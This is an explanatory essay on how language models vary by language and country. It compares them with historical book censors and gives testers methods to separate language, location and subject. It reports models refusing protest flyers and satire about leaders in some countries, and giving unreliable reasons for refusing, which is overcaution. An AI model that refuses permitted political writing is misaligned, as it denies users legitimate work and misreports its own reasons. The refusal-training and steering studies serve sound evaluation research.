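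A model can also apply a country's restrictions because of what the request is about. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes tests of ten models from six developers. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. Its researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places, writing every request in English and sending it from an address in Australia. Five of the places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or don't enforce them.

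The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the first group and 14 percent of those about the second. Some refusals cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which ban insulting the monarch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one response it wrote that it could not criticise any political leader in this way. However, it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. As the Oversight Board warns, a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

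Nothing in the requests mentioned Australia, so the models probably had no information about where the user was. The flyer request also placed the protest in the country it concerned. A model might have responded as if the user was about to hand out flyers in Bangkok and could go to prison for it. Another part of the study, which asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, offers some evidence of this. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for the other countries. The Oversight Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to criticise China or Saudi Arabia, but testing that case would require a request that places the protest in Brisbane.

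Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten despite its strong protections for free speech, which is hard to explain if models simply absorb a country's laws. Perhaps the models are more likely to refuse anything that touches on a dispute with China. The legal climate also made no clear difference to how often models refused to give an opinion (41 percent for both groups) or to write about violence against leaders (nearly always).

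A test that only compares languages could miss this kind of restriction, because a model that refuses to mock the Thai king in both Thai and English shows no difference between them. Testers can find it by separately varying the language, the country where the user claims to live and the country under discussion. With Thai and English, users in Thailand and Australia, and the kings of Thailand and Britain, each request has eight versions. If the model refuses all four versions about the Thai king and none of the others, the refusals come from the subject. If it refuses only when the user claims to live in Thailand, it is applying Thai law, rightly or wrongly, to someone bound by that law.

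### Local adaptation or one answer for everyone

The best argument for adapting answers to a country is that a model can't avoid assuming one. As long as the default is largely American, giving everyone the same answer may mean giving them the American one. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) adds that few countries can build a leading model themselves, and that governments want systems that respect their laws and reflect their norms. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

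Companies also have to obey the law where they operate, and democracies restrict speech too. Germany, for instance, bans Holocaust denial. A company that rejected every local restriction might have to leave some countries, and its former users might switch to a local product that hides more.

On the other side, Suzor warns in *An Export We Don't Want* of "censorship-by-proxy", in which restrictive laws affect people wherever they live. Suzor, a law scholar and member of the Oversight Board, accepts that carelessness may explain much of what the Board found. But a user who gets an incomplete answer is just as poorly informed if the omission was unintentional. If everyone gets the same facts, people abroad can notice when something is missing. And once a company has built a way to change the facts for one government, other governments can ask for the same.

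But a uniform answer protects users only if it is the full answer. A developer could also make answers uniform by applying the strictest country's rules everywhere, which is close to what happened when models cited Thai law to a user in Australia. The Oversight Board itself points to a narrower option that social media companies use, a form of local adaptation that limits the reach of censorship by blocking a post only in the country whose law forbids it.

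Both sides could therefore accept local emergency numbers and object to imposing Thai restrictions on Australians. They disagree about whether a company should ever omit a true and important fact for users in a country whose law requires the omission, if the alternative is offering no service there.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's published position is a compromise. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, forbids any localisation of ChatGPT from overriding the binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". Under the company's more specific February 2026 statement, ChatGPT's wording and tone may differ from country to country, but localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must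 also identify anything added.

These promises leave several gaps. An omission can change the balance of facts even when it is labeled. OpenAI promises labels only in its own consumer products, so a bank that builds an app on the same model does not have to label omissions. The labels also cover only deliberate changes. If a model gives a slanted answer in Chinese because of its training text, the user gets no notice.

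OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a way to help models use good judgment where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds guidance on using context to understand what people want, and a default of following relevant social norms. This could help a model notice that a user who writes in Persian lives in Berlin, but it could also encourage more guessing from language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The wording on localisation may still have changed, so it is worth checking the current version before holding OpenAI to the 2025 text.

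Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) already treated how far OpenAI would customise ChatGPT for governments as an open question. The harder cases may come from countries with less press freedom than Estonia. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes talks about a version for the United Arab Emirates and presents them as part of a shift towards products that fit local laws, culture and politics.

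Chinese providers have explicit legal duties to restrict content. The Oversight Board found it unclear what companies across the industry do when a local law conflicts with human rights standards. All six developers in its study tell their users not to break local laws, but these rules don't show how the models will answer. The Board wants companies to publish their responses to government requests and to tell users when a restriction has affected an answer, naming the country and the rule.

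### Judging a difference

When a tester finds that a model answers differently in two languages, four questions help to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

1. **Does it vanish when the user states a country?** If so, the model was probably using language as a clue to the country. The tester should also check which answer moved. If "I live in China" makes the English answer as incomplete as the Chinese one, the gap has closed but the problem has spread.
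2. **Does it change facts, or only examples and practical details?** Some facts depend on where the user is, such as the speed limit. The date of a battle does not.
3. **Is the user told?** The answer can name the country it assumes, or the law that caused an omission.
4. **Can the user get the other version?** Ideally they can ask for it in the same language. Switching to English helps only people who read English, much as a French edition in Lisbon helped only people who read French.

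The table applies the second question to four cases.

| Case | What may vary by country | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | The number | The correct number for any country the user names |
| Disputed border | Place names, the order of the claims, legal advice | Who controls the land and who claims it |
| Historical massacre | How much background the reader needs | What happened, who did it and what is uncertain |
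| Advice on a custom | What people usually do | Respect for the user's own choice |

The emergency number is the simplest case, though a mistake could be fatal. Once the user mentions Spain, the answer should be 112 in every language. If the user mentions no country, the model can give the most likely numbers and say where each one works. A bare "911" fails the third question even when it is right, because the user can't tell that it is. Even when Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in the prompt, models sometimes gave the American answer, and such answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models than in less accurate ones.

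Suppose a tester asks in Hindi and in Urdu where the border runs in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. The Hindi answer might reasonably begin with India's claim and the Urdu answer with Pakistan's. Both should say that the other country disputes the claim and who controls which areas. If the user says they publish maps in one of the countries, the answer can explain how that country's law requires them to draw the border, as long as it presents this as a legal requirement. The NVIDIA model that Ko tested went well beyond such differences, because it changed its answer on whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China from no to yes when the script changed.

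The facts of a massacre don't depend on where the reader lives, so the account should not change when a reader states their country. If the law requires an omission, a clear notice that something was left out is much better than a false story. But the answer still fails the second question, and the notice does little for someone who can't find the full account in any language they read.

Adaptation is most useful for questions about customs, but the user's language is often a poor guide to which customs apply. Suppose someone asks in Chinese how much money to give at a wedding. If the couple are Canadian colleagues in Toronto, Chinese custom may not apply, and whose wedding it is matters more than the user's own country. The model should ask whose wedding it is, or explain which custom its answer assumes. Miao and colleagues warn that too much personalisation can reinforce stereotypes and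 overlook people who belong to two cultures.

Advice about a custom can also include a judgement about what men and women should do. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models' writing in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili skewed more towards men than their direct answers about gender in the same countries. Tests in English that named the country understated this shift, so they can't replace tests in the local language. If a woman asks in Hindi whether she should give up her job when she marries, the model can describe what some families expect. But if it tells her to resign when she asks in Hindi and to keep working when she asks in English, it is applying a different judgement about women's roles in each language.

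## Where the comparison with censors fails

Gaevsky wrote down his reasons for holding a Polish translation of *The Betrothed* to a stricter standard than a Russian one. There may be no such reasons to find if a model tells a woman to resign when she asks in Hindi and to keep working when she asks in English. The comparison with censors assumes that somebody made a decision, that there is an original to compare with, that languages are separate, that records exist, and that readers can compare editions. None of these assumptions fully holds for models, and some were doubtful for the censors too.

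### A verdict without an author

A Spanish verdict came from a person who had read the book and objected to particular pages, even when historians can't name him. According to Santos, Castro and Lanza (2021), in *Archival research in translation and censorship*, the censorship office gave book censors numbers from the mid-1940s to keep them anonymous. Where a censor signed his name, usually only the surname is legible.

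A model's political lean may not be anyone's decision. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the political balance of three models' answers changed with the language of the question. It suggests information warfare as one possible cause, since accounts written to influence one public may end up in the training text, but it does not trace any account from the training text to a model's answer. If this is the cause, nobody decided what the model should tell a Russian speaker about Ukraine.

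A tester should therefore say that an answer omits the arrests, and use words like "censors" or "hides" only when there is evidence that someone decided to withhold the information, such as a published rule or a filter's error message.

A company that tests only its English answers has arguably also made a decision about other languages, and if it learns of a gap in Thai and releases the next version unchanged, somebody has accepted the gap. This is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but negligence needs a different remedy from censorship. The company has to test in Thai, because it wrote no rule that it could withdraw.

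### English is only another answer

A historian identifies a censor's cuts by comparing the translation with the source text. This can fail if the source text was altered too, as Santos and colleagues warn was the case for the originals printed in some bilingual Spanish editions, but the historian can then look for the edition published abroad. A model's English answer can't serve as the source text for its answers in other languages, because the model produced them all in the same way.

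English is still a convenient baseline. Most models have learned more from English text than from text in any other language, and many scoring tools work only in English. *Found in Translation* (2025) proposes translating each answer into English and scoring how well it agrees with the English answer. With twelve languages, this takes 11 comparisons instead of the 66 needed to compare every pair. *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, also found that answers in other languages generally matched the English ones more often than they matched each other.

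Agreement with English does not make English neutral, though. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had four models rate 150 everyday situations for each of 90 societies, then again without naming a society. The ratings with no society named resembled the models' ratings for the United States. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a similar default in three open-weight models. When the models had no evidence about the country, their open-ended answers matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of 70 other countries. When the models chose from a list, the difference was at most 11 points, so a multiple-choice test would have missed most of it.

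Testers can easily mistake this default for the truth. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes tests that count any answer as a failure if it differs from the English one or from a single reference answer. Newborns routinely get a tuberculosis vaccine in India but not in the United States, so if a parent asked which vaccines a newborn needs, a Hindi answer that included this one would count as an error in such a test.

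The same mistake can affect methods for making a model's answers consistent across languages. Several of those compared in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) use English as the pivot in training, which can close a gap between languages by copying the faults of the English answers into every other language.

For a settled fact such as the date of a battle, the English answer is often the most accurate one available, so using it as a reference does little harm. For contested questions, it is better to compare every pair of languages. If a model gives the same account in German, Japanese and Hindi but a different one in English, a test with English as its baseline will show three departures. Comparing every pair will show that the other three languages agree and only English differs.

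### What crosses from one language to another

When Spain's censors refused a Catalan edition, the Castilian edition did not change. A model, by contrast, uses the same parameters for every language, so training it in one can change its behaviour in others. Recent experiments suggest that opinions and refusals often spread across languages, while facts spread poorly.

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained two small models to agree with either left-wing or right-wing statements taken from English-language party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted in German, French, Spanish and Italian almost as much as in English. All five are European languages with plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for Arabic or Thai.

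Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, included more distant languages. They gave a Llama model extra text about compassion for animals, then post-trained one copy on general helpfulness and another on programming, both in English. The helpfulness copy then showed less compassion than the programming copy, scoring 32 points lower on English questions and 26 points lower on questions in other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Thai.

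On general moral reasoning, the helpfulness copy was also about 25 points behind in English, but the difference disappeared when the test included Malay and Hindi. This was partly because the programming copy answered Hindi questions in Hindi 60 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the helpfulness copy, and both scored worse when they wrote in Hindi. Testers should therefore record the language of the answer as well as that of the question.

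Refusals spread less evenly across languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with Llama models from which other developers had removed most refusals. They trained the models to refuse harmful requests again, using examples in English alone or in twelve European languages. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the larger model answered harmfully.

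| Language of the request | Before retraining | After training in English only | After training in all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| German | 49.8% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Polish | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Slovak | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |

English training eliminated most of the harmful answers in every language, but the model still gave harmful answers to one in five Slovenian requests. The comparison with the last column is a little unfair, because training in twelve languages also used twelve times as many examples. The altered model had also kept about half of its German refusals, so the English training may have restored old refusals as well as spreading new ones.

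*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that safety training helped languages missing from the training set almost as much as those included. But it often increased refusals of harmless requests as well. A refusal in Estonian therefore doesn't show that anybody wrote a rule for Estonian. Such spillover can also come from languages other than English. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), which tested reinforcement learning in eleven languages, training in Bengali improved two models' Chinese results more than training in any other foreign language did.

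Facts, by contrast, can transfer poorly between languages. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on two languages and added invented facts to the training data, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language and estimated how much one appearance in the foreign language improved the model's answers, as a percentage of the improvement from one appearance in the language of the question. For a small English–Arabic model the figure was 0.9 percent, so a fact had to appear about 110 times in the foreign language to help as much as one appearance in the language of the question. The figure was 1.9 percent for English and Russian, and 5.9 percent in a larger model.

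To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that they shared no tokens. Almost nothing the model learned in one copy transferred to the other. When each pair of matching tokens shared half of its internal representation, transfer rose to 83 percent. This fits the Llama experiment, in which Chinese state news affected answers in Japanese more than answers in Vietnamese, though that experiment measured how favourable the answers were, not which facts the model knew.

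The facts a tester cares about most may be among those that transfer least between languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model that researchers trained further on Persian text. Only a small fraction of what the model had learned in English was available in Persian, and facts related to Persian transferred less well than general ones. If a model knows about an Iranian dissident in English but not in Persian, poor transfer may be the whole explanation.

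A model can also contain a fact but have difficulty expressing it in a particular language. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught a Qwen model about fictional authors in English. It scored 93 percent on English questions about them and 11 percent on German ones. When they asked in German but told the model to answer in English, the score rose by 61 points. Testers can do the same when a fact seems to be missing.

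Xiang and colleagues then trained models to say "I don't know" about some of the authors, which is close to what a censor would want. Doing this in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points in a copy that had learned the facts in Turkish, but had no effect on the Chinese score in a copy that had learned them in Chinese. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that suppression mostly stayed in the language where researchers applied it, with some spread between similar languages such as English and French. We therefore can't assume that a restriction applied in one language will or won't affect the others.

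Historical censors also let decisions about a book in one language affect its treatment in another. The Portuguese office banned the Brazilian translation of *L'Invitée* because it had banned the French edition, and Estonian censors treated a Russian edition as proof that a book was safe. In those cases an official made the connection, but in a model one language can affect another without anyone noticing, so it is risky to treat any language as an untouched control.

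### Few records, but any number of answers

AI developers publish much less about their decisions than Spain's censors left in their files. Weeber and colleagues could not explain why models gave such similar political answers in five languages, partly because the companies hadn't disclosed enough about how they trained them. A published policy helps, but it describes the behavior a company wants, which may differ from how its model behaves.

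A tester can ask a model the same question many times, but nobody can repeat a historical censor's reading of a book. Weeber and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each wording of a question, and a tester with a budget can collect thousands. This matters most for rare behaviour. If a model mentions a fact in one answer out of 200, a tester has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it in ten runs and a 95 percent chance in 600. More runs describe one model's behaviour more accurately, but they don't show who caused it.

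Researchers can also examine the internal activity of an open-weight model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares this activity across different models and identifies a pattern associated with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the model began to bring up the party in answers about controversies in other countries. They also found a pattern associated with American exceptionalism.

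Xiang and colleagues also reversed much of the suppression in their models by adjusting internal activity as the models answered, recovering about half of the suppressed knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Google's Gemma. A historian can't recover a deleted paragraph from the censored book alone. But an internal pattern shows only that a model has learned to produce the party's positions, which could have come from training text as easily as from a rule.

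### Private answers and public editions

Anyone who finds two editions of a novel can compare them, even decades later. Few readers do, because a reader who doesn't suspect a cut has no reason to look for a second edition. Cut editions still circulate in Spain, and *La censura franquista y el patrimonio bibliográfico* (2021) calls on librarians and other specialists to act.

Chatbot users are better off than readers of censored translations in one way, because a bilingual user can repeat a question in another language within seconds. But each answer is private, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. The model also changes. Weeber and colleagues cite research that found ChatGPT's political answers became less left-leaning over successive versions. If the company withdraws an old version, nobody outside the company can repeat tests on it.

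A tester therefore has to create the record that a library would otherwise keep. It should include the full prompts and answers, the date, the exact model version and the settings. An open-weight model is a safer choice for a study that others may want to check in five years, because anyone with a saved copy can run it again.

### What the Spanish archive leaves out

The comparison is also weakened by gaps in the archives. Spain has some of the best records. Its state archive holds censorship files from 1938 to 1983, and Santos and colleagues consider the collections largely preserved, whereas more than a fifth of the Portuguese reading reports are missing. But most of the translated film scripts have disappeared from the Spanish files. Most publishers' archives, which could have shown what publishers cut before they applied for permission, are also lost.

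Some books never had a censorship file. In 1944 the government exempted religious, scientific and technical books from prior censorship, along with Spanish literature written before 1800 and translations of classic authors. If a historian finds no file for a translation, the book may have been exempt, or the publisher may have lost interest or been afraid to apply.

The surviving documents aren't always truthful, either. From 1966, publishers had to register with the state and submit a publishing plan, and some opponents of the regime managed to register by keeping their plans very vague. Interviews can fill some gaps, but censors read so many books that they would struggle to remember a particular one, and few have wanted to talk about the work.

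The archive's catalogue also affects what historians study. Its databases don't list verdicts or identify translations. Until the mid-2000s, researchers could consult a card index that gave the verdicts, but the cards are now inside the files they describe. Since the files aren't digitised, historians have to open them one by one, which favours famous books they already know to look for.

A collection on imported books could show which foreign editions Spaniards were allowed to buy while the Spanish translations were banned. From 1965, importers listed up to 25 titles on a form, and the censors wrote yes or no beside each one. Few researchers have used these lists, partly because they need staff permission to consult the database and then have to find the box numbers in paper indexes.

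Striking cases are easy to overvalue. Meseguer points out that comparing texts closely takes so much work that most studies cover only a few books, and that general conclusions would require many such studies. The case of Anne Frank's diary is memorable because the Spanish and Catalan editions differ, but scholars rarely write about books that passed unchanged in both languages, such as a cookery book. Chance also affected what was published. A play could reach Estonian readers because a scholar happened to bring a typescript home from Prague.

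Historians have a partial answer to this. Santos and colleagues' research group compiles a catalogue of translations from the censorship files before selecting texts to compare. *Mapping translated theatre in Spain through censorship archives* (2017) adds that the files reveal foreign plays and authors that standard editions leave out. Such a catalogue corrects for the bias toward famous works, but it can't include books that publishers were too frightened to submit.

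The bias in the sample does limited harm if people testing models use the archives only as a source of hypotheses, since one well-documented case is enough to suggest something to test.

### Mistaking a gap for intent, and no gap for openness

Each assumption leads to its own mistakes when a tester carries it over from the archives.

| Assumption | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Somebody decided | Reading intent into a language gap |
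| There is an original | Counting every departure from English as a distortion |
| Languages are separate | Using a language as an untouched control, or missing a restriction that has spread to all of them |
| Records explain decisions | Treating a company's policy as proof of what its model does |
| Readers can compare editions | Expecting users to notice an omission, or an old result to hold for a new version |

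Inferring developers' intent from differences between models' answers can be a mistake, even when politics gives the developers a motive. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian on Russian disinformation. The models' answers did not consistently favor the side of the people who adapted them. The paper suggests that the Russian training text may have included more journalism rebutting the state's claims, because Russian writers have argued over those claims for decades.

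Small gaps between languages may not reflect a political difference in the model. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), changing the language often moved a model's position on a political compass by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian generally stayed in that region in all 14 languages. The paper treats language mainly as a factor in the measurement, and wording or translation could account for shifts of this size.

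Matching answers across languages also don't show that a model is unrestricted. In Weeber and colleagues' experiment, political training in English readily changed answers in other languages. Existing biases can be just as uniform. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that models favoured some countries over others, with only marginal differences between prompts in English, Russian, French and Chinese.

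Finding a lean that is the same in every language requires comparing a model's answers with something other than its answers in another language. Liu and colleagues used fictional towns to do this for refusals, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used surveys of people to do it for values. All 20 models it tested, including those made in China, answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. Asking in Chinese reduced this lean only slightly, so comparing the Chinese and English answers would have revealed very little of it.
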